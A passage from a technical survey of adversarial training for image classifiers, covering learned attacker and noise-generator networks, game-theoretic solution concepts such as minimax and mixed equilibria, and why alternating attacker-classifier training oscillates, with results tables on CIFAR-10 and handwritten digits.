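Here $e$ holds the seven scores, $\kappa$ is random noise from a particular distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the weight in $\gamma$ falls on one method, as in a random draw, but $\gamma$ still varies smoothly with the scores. The loss gradient can therefore reach the attacker's weights without REINFORCE. This introduces a slight distortion, because a smooth $\gamma$ never puts all its weight on one method. The attacker takes one gradient step per batch, and its only reward is the classifier's loss.

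As an attack, it is slightly stronger than PGD. On four published robust classifiers, ten steps lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points more than ten PGD steps did. Used in training with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it gave these results:

| Training method | Clean, PGD | Clean, automated attacker | AutoAttack, PGD | AutoAttack, automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 84.54% | 47.04% | 48.36% |
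| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.54% | 53.08% | 55.03% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.53% | 51.10% | 52.38% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 87.54% | 54.04% | 54.86% |

The gains of roughly one to two points are similar to the strategy network's but require far less computation. An epoch of AWP training took 970 seconds instead of 920. The attacker has 7.9 million weights, 17% as many as the classifier, but PGD's passes through the classifier still take most of the time.

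The PGD baseline in the first row, 47.04%, is well below the 51.69% that Jia and colleagues measured for the same architecture with early stopping. Even with the automated attacker's improvement, the result stays below 51.69%, so the gain in that row is smaller than the difference between two ways of running the baseline. The TRADES and AWP baselines agree closely across the two papers, which makes the gains over them easier to believe.

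*SORA* adapts step sizes for fast adversarial training with a hand-written method rather than a learned network. It compares its results with those of ATAS, another adaptive method from 2022.

### A generator trained to lower the loss

In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) train a Meta Noise Generator to alter training images so that the classifier becomes more robust to later attacks. The generator gets no reward for damaging the classifier. They wanted robustness to several types of perturbation at once, because a classifier trained against one type is often weak against another. The types differ in how they limit the perturbation's size. The $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to the change in each pixel, the $\ell_1$ limit to the sum of all absolute pixel changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels, and the $\ell_2$ limit to the square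 root of the sum of squared changes.

PGD still supplies the attacks. For each batch, the method picks one of the three types at random and computes adversarial examples $x_{\text{adv}}$. The generator, a small convolutional network, takes the clean image and random noise and outputs a second altered image $x_{\text{gen}}$ within the same limit. Then come three updates:

1. A trial update trains a temporary copy of the classifier on the generated images: $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{\text{gen}}, y)$.
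2. The generator's weights $\phi$ take a step that lowers $L(\hat\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$, the temporary copy's loss on the PGD examples.
3. The real classifier trains on the PGD examples, with an extra term that penalises differences between its outputs on the clean, attacked and generated versions of an image.

The generator affects the loss in the second step only through $\hat\theta$. For a small $\alpha$, that loss is approximately

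$$L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) \;-\; \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{\text{gen}}, y)$$

so the generator learns to produce images on which the classifier's update points in the same direction as its update on real attacks. This isn't the opposite of fooling the classifier. Images with a high loss tend to produce large gradients, which make the product larger if the direction is right. But a damaging image whose gradient points elsewhere earns nothing.

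The table below shows the results on CIFAR-10. The "all attacks" column gives the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every attack of every type, including AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | All attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ only | 86.8% | 44.9% | 26.2% | 55.0% | 25.6% | 4.5 |
| Worst of the three types | 84.2% | 39.9% | 57.9% | 64.5% | 39.7% | 16.3 |
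| Three types merged into one search | 82.7% | 43.5% | 54.3% | 63.1% | 42.7% | 16.7 |
| Meta Noise Generator | 81.7% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 65.2% | 41.4% | 8.4 |

Madaan and colleagues' generator has the best average accuracy over the three attack types, 57.2% against 54.1% for the runner-up, and takes half the training time. The merged search is slightly better on the strictest measure, accuracy under all attacks, and also has higher clean accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the two are nearly equal under all attacks, at 34.2% for the generator and 34.1% for the merged search, but the generator has a clean accuracy of 92.6% against 81.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the generator again leads on average and trails slightly under all attacks.

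Some of the robustness carried over to attacks that none of these methods had trained on. Under small rotations and shifts, the method's accuracy on house numbers was 65.0%, compared with 58.7% for the best competing method, but it had no advantage on CIFAR-10. It also made fewer errors on images with blur, fog and similar corruptions, although its training for that test had included four other corruptions.

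Madaan and colleagues tried replacing the trained generator with plain random noise, a check missing from Baytaş and Deb's work. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under all attacks was 35.0% with neither noise nor the consistency term, 40.6% with random noise and the consistency term, and 41.4% when the generator replaced the random noise. On house numbers the figures were 26.2%, 31.1% and 34.2%. The consistency term accounts for most of the gain, particularly on CIFAR-10, and the generator adds a smaller but real amount.

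### Fooling the classifier or teaching it

These designs disagree about what makes a good training partner. The automated attacker's only reward is damage, the Meta Noise Generator's is later robustness, and the strategy network's is a mixture. The most direct comparison is the one that Jia and colleagues made when they switched rewards on and off with a small CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Rewards used | Clean | AutoAttack |
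|---|---|---|
| Damage | 81.83% | 49.06% |
| Damage and later robustness | 81.54% | 49.34% |
| Damage and later clean accuracy | 81.90% | 49.20% |
| All three | 82.30% | 49.89% |

Rewarding the attacker for the classifier's later robustness helps by less than a percentage point. Jia and colleagues didn't test this reward alone, without also rewarding the attacker for raising the classifier's loss. Madaan and colleagues did train a generator only for later robustness, but they compared it with random noise, not with the same network trained to raise the loss. It is therefore still unclear which objective works better. The other evidence is indirect.

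The argument for training against the most damaging perturbations rests on the minimax formula, in which the classifier is trained on the worst case. A weaker attacker leaves some harmful perturbations untested. Xu and colleagues call it generally accepted that stronger perturbations yield more robust models. Results for friendly adversarial training, which deliberately looks for the least harmful adversarial examples, fit this view. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, it reached 87.97% clean accuracy but only 47.48% under AutoAttack, four points below ordinary PGD training. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also proves that robustness on new data generally requires a larger perturbation budget in training than in testing, but it recommends making the training budget only slightly larger, not nearly double, as the strategy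 network can set it.

However, adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), larger training budgets make it worse. The automated attacker doesn't prevent it. With a small classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD peaked at 52.96% and ended at 44.59%, almost the same as with ordinary PGD training. Rewarding an attacker for damage on training images doesn't train it to prevent overfitting, because the reward doesn't measure robustness on other images. The later-robustness rewards in LAS-AT and the Meta Noise Generator have a similar limitation, because they test the updated classifier on the images it has just trained on.

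The best recent evidence that harder examples aren't always better comes from *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a classifier got them wrong during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.71%. The classifier seems to learn nothing general about robustness from the hardest images. Training with PGD on the hardest 10,000 alone gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, worse than guessing, although ordinary training on the same images gave a clean accuracy of 77.60%.

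The result shows that a high loss can mark an example the classifier can only memorise. It doesn't show that PGD should be weaker, because it concerns hard images rather than hard perturbations. The effect grows with the budget, which matters for a network that may set a budget of 15. However, removing the hard images lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

The case for limiting an attack's strength is clearer in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards over many actions. An attack that is too strong can make the task impossible, and the agent then learns nothing. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schott, Gherbi and colleagues train a network to predict how well the agent can still do under an attack of a given size. They use it to choose a size at each moment that still lets the agent close a set fraction of the gap between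 worst-case and normal performance. On one simulated running task, fractions from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 beat both fixed and random attack sizes. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), agents trained against a weak attacker also became robust to attackers with three and five times its budget. A classifier is less likely to face an impossible task, because a small enough budget leaves the correct label recognisable.

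*AROID* (2023) builds the compromise into the reward for its network, which chooses how to crop, recolour or otherwise vary each training image before the attack. The reward is higher for variations that leave the classifier more vulnerable, but a second term keeps the images from becoming so difficult that performance suffers.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring damage by the loss. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, while another leaves it with 0.45 and gives a single rival 0.50. The first gives a loss of 1.20 and the second 0.80, but only the second causes a mistake. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) concludes that the two players need separate objectives. The attacker should maximise errors, which it can do by solving a smooth problem for each class, while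 the classifier keeps minimising a smooth loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that training this way reduces robust overfitting, so a classifier trained with a partner that aims only to fool it may generalise better if the partner is rewarded for causing mistakes.

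## What counts as a solution of the game

Where a contest between an attacker and a classifier ought to end depends on who moves first and on whether the players may act at random. Both points already arise in a game with two choices on each side. A detector relies on feature A or feature B of its input, and an attacker corrupts one of the two. The error is 1 if the attacker corrupts the feature in use and 0 otherwise:

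| | Attacker corrupts A | Attacker corrupts B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector relies on A | 1 | 0 |
| Detector relies on B | 0 | 1 |

If the detector chooses first and the attacker sees the choice, the attacker corrupts that feature and the error is 1. This is the minimax value, the lowest error that the detector can guarantee against an attacker who replies. If the attacker chooses first, the detector uses the other feature and the error is 0. This is the maximin value, the highest error that the attacker can guarantee. A saddle point is a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own choice. No cell of the table is a saddle point, because the detector can lower the error by switching features in any cell with a 1, and the attacker can raise it by switching in any cell with a 0.

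If both players flip a coin, the average error is one half, and neither player can improve on it by changing its own probabilities. Game theorists call such a pair of random strategies a mixed equilibrium. The detector does no worse if it announces that it flips a coin, as long as the attacker has to act before the coin lands.

### Published weights make the classifier move first

Hamm and Mehra apply this analysis to networks. A white-box attacker can train against the classifier's finished weights, so the classifier in effect moves first. The right target is then the minimax solution, the weights $\theta$ with the lowest loss against the attacker's best response to them. It is a cautious target, since an attacker who doesn't know the weights, or who trains badly, will do less damage. The opposite order, in which the defender knows the attack in advance, is less realistic but gives a lower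 bound:

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta F(\theta, \phi) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\phi F(\theta, \phi)$$

To see why, suppose the attacker plays its maximin weights and the classifier plays its minimax weights. The resulting loss is at least the left-hand side, because the attacker's weights guarantee that much against any classifier, and at most the right-hand side, because the classifier's weights keep the loss at or below that value against any attacker. If a saddle point exists, the two sides are equal, so the order of play does not affect the value of the game.

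In their FGSM experiments on handwritten digits, retraining against only the latest attack led to something close to the two-by-two game. With a budget of 0.2, a classifier retrained on one set of FGSM examples misclassified 1.1% of them, but 81.6% of the new examples that FGSM computed against it. After another round of retraining, it misclassified 1.0% of the second set and 90.4% of the first.

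Hamm and Mehra therefore searched for the minimax solution directly, using a gradient-norm penalty that makes the classifier account for the attacker's next step. On digits, they compared this method with plain alternating updates by training a new attacker network against each finished classifier. With a budget of 0.4, the error was 36.4% for the minimax search and 89.7% for plain alternation. With budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, plain alternation was slightly better in the worst case, and on CIFAR-10 the two methods performed similarly. The methods can evidently produce different classifiers, but a lower error doesn't prove that either classifier is the minimax solution.

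Even an exact solution would leave the amortisation gap open. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks remained very effective against classifiers trained with attacker networks.

### Local solutions

A saddle point is guaranteed, under mild further conditions, when the loss is convex in the classifier's weights and concave in the attacker's. Neural network losses meet neither condition. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give a smooth example with no saddle point, $f(x, y) = \sin(x + y)$, where the classifier picks $x$ and the attacker picks $y$. Whoever moves second can set the sum to any value, so the minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is −1. Wherever the slope is zero, $f$ is at a maximum in both variables or a minimum in both, so one player can always gain by moving slightly.

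A minimax solution does exist whenever the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. Finding it is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does so efficiently for every such loss. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version that keeps the order of play. A pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a local minimax point if $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*, y)$ and if, for every small enough radius $r$, $x^*$ is a local minimum of

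$$g_r(x) = \max_{\|y - y^*\| \le r} f(x, y)$$

A small change to the classifier is thus evaluated by the loss after the attacker's best nearby response. At a local saddle point, the change would be evaluated with the attacker held fixed.

For the function $f(x, y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, the point $(0, 0)$ is a local minimax point but not a saddle. It is not a saddle because, if the attacker stays at $y = 0$, the classifier can lower the loss to $-x^2$ by moving away from $x = 0$. But the attacker can reply with $y = 2.5x$, which raises the loss to $5.25x^2$. With this reply, the loss is lowest at $x = 0$, which makes $(0, 0)$ a local minimax point.

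Jin and colleagues connect the definition to gradient training in which the attacker's step size is $\gamma$ times the classifier's. In the limit of very small steps and very large $\gamma$, the stable resting points of training are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some borderline cases. In the example above, $(0, 0)$ is a stable resting point only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1. Taking several attacker steps per classifier step, as Wang and Yu do with five, has much the same effect as increasing $\gamma$. The Generative Adversarial Trainer's much slower attacker has the opposite effect. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will come to rest, and for any fixed $\gamma$ some losses have other resting points as well.

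A game may have no local minimax point, and a global minimax solution need not be a local one. For the loss $f(x, y) = 0.2xy - \cos y$, with $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the minimax solution is $x = 0$. There, the attacks $y = \pi$ and $y = -\pi$ do equal damage, and moving $x$ either way strengthens one of them. The loss has a slope in $x of about 0.63 against the first attack and −0.63 against the second, so training against only one pushes the classifier away from the solution, and the slopes can cancel only if it trains on both.

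Jin and colleagues prove that the global solution is also a local minimax point if, for every $x$, all the attacker's local maxima are equally high and the loss is strongly concave near each one. In PGD restarts by Mądry's group, the final losses cluster tightly, which roughly fits the first condition. But those restarts optimize perturbations of single images, and the loss may behave differently as a function of an attacker network's weights.

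### Randomised players

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that a game between deterministic players can lack a saddle point even when the classifier can be very flexible. The proof assumes two classes and data that can occur anywhere in the input space, and it allows any classifier with a continuous score. The attacker is penalized, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, either for each input it changes or for the average size of its changes.

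Because of this penalty, the attacker changes only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The classifier's best reply is to reverse its predictions in a strip along the boundary, after which the old attack is no longer the best. The theorem by Pinot and colleagues rules out a classifier that is also the best reply to the best attack against it. They conclude that adversarial training can never achieve a perfect defence, but the theorem doesn't rule out a minimax solution.

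Whether the attacker is penalized for perturbing inputs matters a great deal. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) considers a game with no such penalty, and a saddle point exists. The classifier is linear, with a hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. The features are independent given the label, and each feature's averages for the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. Every saddle point then has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to any feature whose class averages are no further from zero than the perturbation budget.

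Suppose a feature averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the perturbation budget is 0.2. The largest perturbation swaps the two averages, so a retrained classifier could use the feature in reverse. The saddle-point attacker moves both averages only to zero, which makes the feature useless to the classifier. Once the classifier ignores the feature, perturbing it has no effect, so the attacker cannot gain by changing its perturbation either. Balcan and colleagues prove that alternating best responses can fail to reach this saddle point.

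A randomised classifier can do better than a deterministic one. Pinot and colleagues start from any deterministic classifier $h_1$, take the best attack on it, and add a second classifier $h_2$ that is the best reply to that attack. Using $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise gives a strictly lower worst-case risk than $h_1$ alone, for any $\alpha$ between $\max(\lambda, 1 - \lambda)$ and 1. They prove this for a deterministic attacker penalised for each input it changes, and prove a similar result for a penalty based on the size of the perturbation.

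*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both players randomise. In its example, every input with label −1 is at 0, inputs with label +1 are split evenly between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only below −0.5, and another only above 0.5. Each classifier alone is wrong on every attacked input. Choosing between them by coin flip lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4, because an attacker moving an input away from 0 has to guess which classifier will be used.

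Their general theorem states that the minimax and maximin values are equal when both players can randomise, provided that the loss is non-negative and bounded, and takes the higher value wherever it jumps as the input changes. For ordinary networks, counting each mistake as 1 meets these conditions if ties count as mistakes. The attacker then always has an optimal strategy, and the classifier can get as close to its optimum as desired, so an approximate equilibrium always exists. An exact equilibrium exists if the classifier can attain its optimum. This is guaranteed if there are finitely many classifiers, or if the weights come from a closed, bounded set and the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the weights change.

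Which player needs to randomise still depends on who moves first. Against a fixed mixture of classifiers, the attacker gains nothing by randomising, because one well-chosen perturbation per input does as much damage as any random choice. The attacker does need randomness if it commits first. A defender who publishes a mixture is also moving first, so it needs randomness too and must draw the classifier only after the attack has arrived.

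The theorem doesn't explain how to find the equilibrium. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, propose an algorithm called FRAT, which keeps a few classifiers and a probability for each. Every round has three steps:

1. The attacker perturbs each image by PGD with added random noise, using the gradient of the mixture's average loss.
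2. Each classifier takes a gradient step that lowers its loss on the perturbed images.
3. The algorithm multiplies each classifier's probability by $e^{-\eta' L}$, where $L$ is that classifier's loss and $\eta'$ is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Classifiers with lower losses thus become more likely.

Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with infinitely many classifiers and continuous time, converges to a mixed equilibrium at a rate of roughly $1/T$ over time $T$. They assume a smooth, bounded loss, a compact weight space without boundary, and starting distributions that assign some probability to every region. The rate also requires the classifiers' own weights to move extremely slowly, at a speed of order $1/T^2$. The proof therefore relies mostly on reweighting infinitely many initial classifiers, which is very different from what happens with four trained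 networks.

In their CIFAR-10 tests, the first attack raises cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes, and the second raises a loss based on differences between class scores:

| Training | Classifiers | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | Score-difference attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 1 | 80.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | 80.6% | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
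| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2% | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

FRAT scores 1.8 points higher than standard training under both attacks, but each training step takes 3.19 seconds instead of 0.72. The table doesn't show whether a single larger classifier could have gained as much from the same training time. Meunier and colleagues had reported a gain of more than one point for their own mixtures, but those mixtures show no gain in this comparison.

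The change is larger for Pinot and colleagues' mixture. In their tests, it had 55% accuracy under PGD adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for standard training. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) explains why that test was weak. For a mixture of linear classifiers, each adapted PGD run is equivalent to ordinary PGD against their average. If two classifiers have nearly opposite weights, their average has almost no slope, so the attack has little effect even though a perturbation aimed at either one would work. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes stronger attacks, including one that steps towards each classifier's decision boundary in turn.

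The defender may not always need fresh randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) draws random settings in advance and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. With enough draws, the vote's adversarial loss is closely related to that of the random classifier. This doesn't help the detector in the two-by-two game, because a majority vote over coin flips made in advance still picks either A or B, and an attacker who knows the result corrupts that feature.

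### Adversarial Example Games

An attacker who can't see or query the target classifier has to commit first. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, train an attacker network for this situation. It knows only a class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the target, such as all networks of a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. The attacker $g$ receives an image, its label and random noise $z$, and trains against a stand-in classifier $f$ from the same class:

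$$\max_g \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f,\, g(x, y, z),\, y\big)\big]$$

Let $V$ be the value of this game. Against the optimal attacker, the best classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ has an average loss of $V$ and every other classifier has at least that, including those the attacker was not trained against, so the attack should transfer. Perturbations computed on one fixed classifier have no such guarantee, because they may exploit a weakness that others don't share. But $V$ can be low, and it cannot rise as the class grows, since a larger class may contain classifiers that are harder to fool.

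Bose and colleagues prove that the minimum and maximum can be swapped, which gives the game an equilibrium, if the loss, the distance that defines the budget, and the class of classifiers are all convex, and the attacker can use any function that stays within the budget. The class of all possible classifiers is convex, as is the class of linear classifiers on fixed features. The class of networks with one fixed architecture is not convex, but Bose and colleagues argue that it is close enough to convex to approximate the equilibrium.

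For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the optimal attacker needs no randomness and moves the two classes towards each other. If the best linear detector under attack has a positive first weight and a negative second one, like the toy detector's $(2, -1)$, the attacker adds $(-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ to every input labelled +1 and $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ to every input labelled −1. This is the worst perturbation for every linear detector whose weights have those signs.

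In practice, the stand-in classifier also trains on clean images, because a realistic target would classify those well. When the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its exact training data, it fooled unseen CIFAR-10 classifiers 87.0% of the time, versus 84.0% for the best fixed attack. An attacker trained on VGG-16 raised the error rates of four other architectures to 85–96%, versus 59–65% for the best fixed attack. The theorem doesn't cover the second result because the targets' architectures differed from the one used in training. Against the public classifier that Mądry's group trained with PGD, the error rate rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

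### Whether the players should share one loss

So far both players have competed over one quantity. Ideally that would be the number of mistakes, but it changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy instead. Meunier and colleagues show that a convex loss and a convex set of weights would remove the gap between minimax and maximin even without randomness. They also cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the number of mistakes under attack.

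In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues object to having the attacker maximise cross-entropy instead of classification error. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the classifier limits its errors by minimising it. But the attacker can raise the bound without causing any more errors. Solving the minimax problem therefore need not produce a robust classifier, even if both players optimise perfectly.

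Their attacker works with the class scores $s_j$ directly. A mistake occurs when some wrong class $j$ has a higher score than the true class $y$, so the attacker looks for

$$\max_{j \ne y} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big[s_j(x + \delta) - s_y(x + \delta)\big]$$

If the true maximum of the score difference is negative, no allowed perturbation causes a mistake, although a gradient search may miss that maximum. In the previous section's example, the score difference is −1.35 for the perturbation with the higher cross-entropy and 0.11 for the one that causes a mistake, so this attacker picks the latter.

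The classifier still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker tries to cause errors, so there is no longer a single quantity whose saddle point could be the solution. The classifier still moves first, and its goal is to find the weights with the lowest cross-entropy after the attacker responds.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls the resulting algorithm BETA. As an attack, BETA matches the strongest existing methods and sometimes beats them. Training with it reduces robust overfitting, but the resulting classifiers are only about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, so it hasn't clearly raised the best robustness achieved.

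For a detector with two classes, the objection doesn't apply if the attacker treats each input separately, because the perturbation with the highest logistic loss also gives the true class its lowest score. It does apply to an attacker network, which has to compromise between inputs. Suppose one input is already misclassified, with a score of −1 for its true class, and another is classified correctly, with a score of 0.2. Lowering the first score to −2 adds 0.81 to the total loss but causes no new mistake, while lowering the second to −0.2 adds only 0.20 but causes one. An attacker network trained on the average loss would lower the first score.

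## Why training oscillates or stalls, and what steadies it

A game can have a solution that gradient training never reaches. In a simple example, the classifier chooses a number $u$ to lower the loss $f(u, v) = uv$, and the attacker chooses a number $v$ to raise it. We can think of $u$ as the weight the classifier gives to some feature, and $v$ as how far the attacker shifts that feature towards the wrong class. The only saddle point is $(0, 0)$, where the classifier ignores the feature and the attacker leaves it alone.

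### Circling the solution

The slope of the loss is $v$ in the direction of $u$, and $u$ in the direction of $v$. If both players move at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the classifier subtracts $0.1v$ from $u$ and the attacker adds $0.1u$ to $v$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_{t+1} \\ v_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_t \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

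The squared distance from the solution becomes $(u - 0.1v)^2 + (v + 0.1u)^2 = 1.01\,(u^2 + v^2)$, so every step multiplies it by 1.01 and the players spiral outwards. A full turn takes about 63 steps and leaves them 37% further away. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

In the usual training loop the players take turns. The attacker moves first, and the classifier then responds to the new $v$, which changes one entry of the matrix:

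$$\begin{pmatrix} u_{t+1} \\ v_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_t \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is now exactly 1, and the quantity $u^2 + v^2 + 0.1uv$ stays constant, so the players follow an ellipse around the solution forever. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) proves more generally that plain gradient steps fail to converge on every bilinear loss (the version of $uv$ with many numbers per player) under every schedule of step sizes that are zero or positive.

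Jiang and colleagues use the same example with a step size of 0.0001, which makes the outward spiral so slow that it looks like a circle. They attribute the cycle to an attacker that hasn't solved its inner maximisation. The example supports this explanation if $v$ is restricted to a range, say −1 to 1. An attacker that always jumps to its best reply then makes the loss $|u|$, and small classifier steps bring $u$ to within one step of zero. But if the classifier also jumps to its best reply, within the same range, each jump reverses the other player's best choice, and both numbers keep switching between −1 and 1.

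### Eighty rounds of retraining

Image classifiers behave in a similar way when they retrain fully on each new attack. In Hamm and Mehra's 80 rounds of FGSM attacks on handwritten digits, the classifier retrained each time on an equal mixture of the new adversarial examples and clean digits. With a budget of 0.1, on pixels running from −1 to 1, the error rates were:

| Classifier | First attack | Second attack | New attack on this classifier |
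|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 44.6% | 7.3% | 44.6% |
| After round 2 | 31.1% | 0.9% | 44.2% |
| After round 80 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| One gradient step per attack | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

The second-round classifier has an error rate of 0.9% on the newest attack it trained on and 31.1% on the previous one. The first round of retraining had cut the error on that earlier attack to 1.0%, so the second round undid most of the improvement. Against a newly computed attack, the classifier does no better than an undefended one.

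By round 80 the classifier resists the old attacks as well as the latest one, and a new attack causes an error rate of 11.7% instead of 44.2%. Hamm and Mehra don't explain the improvement. If each round continued from the previous weights, the classifier may have retained some of what it learned from each attack, so later rounds had less to change. The classifier forgets more with larger budgets. With a budget of 0.4, the round-80 classifier has an error rate of 3.1% on a new FGSM attack but 68.8% on the first one.

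The progress doesn't carry over to attack networks, as the earlier test with a budget of 0.2 showed. With a budget of 0.1, an attack network caused more errors on the round-80 classifier (78.6%) than on the undefended one (69.7%).

In the last row of the table, the classifier instead takes a single gradient step on each attack before FGSM computes a new one. This did much better against new attacks than 80 complete retrainings did. At the 0.4 budget, it also roughly halved the error on the first attack, to 35.5%. Taking a small step towards the best reply seems safer than moving all the way to it.

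### Weights that keep changing sign

Balcan and colleagues use the linear game from the previous section to explain why complete retraining can go on forever. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker's budget is large enough to push each of its class averages to zero or beyond.

In the earlier example, a feature averages 0.1 for the class +1 and the budget is 0.2. The attacker first lowers the average to −0.1, and the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker raises the average to 0.3, and retraining makes the weight positive again. In every second round, the feature looks three times as informative as it is in the clean data, so training favors using it.

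Let $w^{(t)}$ be the classifier's weights after round $t$, and $\mu_i$ the average of feature $i$ for the class +1. Because the weights on non-robust features can't keep their sign, the change in one round has a lower limit:

$$\|w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)}\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{|\mu_i| < \epsilon} \big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

Training can settle only if the weights on the non-robust features shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that they don't when one robust feature is right only some of the time and many weak features together predict the label well. The proof assumes a perturbation budget more than twice the average of each weak feature and a strong enough penalty on large weights.

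At the game's saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, the attacker shifts each robust feature by the full budget, but shifts each non-robust feature only until its average is zero, so the classifier ignores it. Alternating best responses do not reach this equilibrium because the attacker always uses the full budget, which pushes the non-robust feature's average past zero and makes the feature informative again.

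For a linear classifier there is a way round the problem. The worst perturbation has a known formula, so one can put it directly into the classifier's loss:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\, w \cdot x + \epsilon \|w\|_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The loss now accounts for the attacker's response to any change in the weights, so the classifier gains nothing by reversing the sign of a weight. Balcan and colleagues call training with this loss optimal adversarial training and prove that it also gives the non-robust features zero weight.

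One experiment compared alternating training with optimal adversarial training on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. The classifier trained by alternation had 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Optimal adversarial training gave 70% on both, which is what the robust feature alone can provide. The robust accuracies are exact because, for a linear classifier, one can calculate each input's distance from the decision boundary.

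They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a perturbation budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternation and 80% with the direct method, and the weights were still changing almost three times as much from round to round under alternation as under the direct method. With only one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. Adding a second step lowered robust accuracy under alternation by about ten points. Ordinary adversarial training takes one classifier step per batch, so it probably avoids most of this harm, as the one-step schedule did for Hamm and Mehra.

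### Anticipating the attacker's next step

A deep network has no formula for the worst perturbation, but the classifier can at least anticipate the attacker's next gradient step. Hamm and Mehra derive their gradient-norm penalty from this idea. Suppose the attacker is about to move with step size $\sigma$, to $\phi^+ = \phi + \sigma \nabla_\phi F(\theta, \phi)$. A change in $\theta$ affects the loss directly, and it also affects where the attacker will go. The derivative of the loss therefore has approximately two terms:

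$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta, \phi^+) \;+\; \sigma \, \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi} \, \nabla_\phi F$$

The second term is the gradient of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\|\nabla_\phi F\|^2$ with respect to $\theta$. Adding that expression to the loss, with an adjustable weight $\gamma$ in place of $\sigma$, gives the penalised loss:

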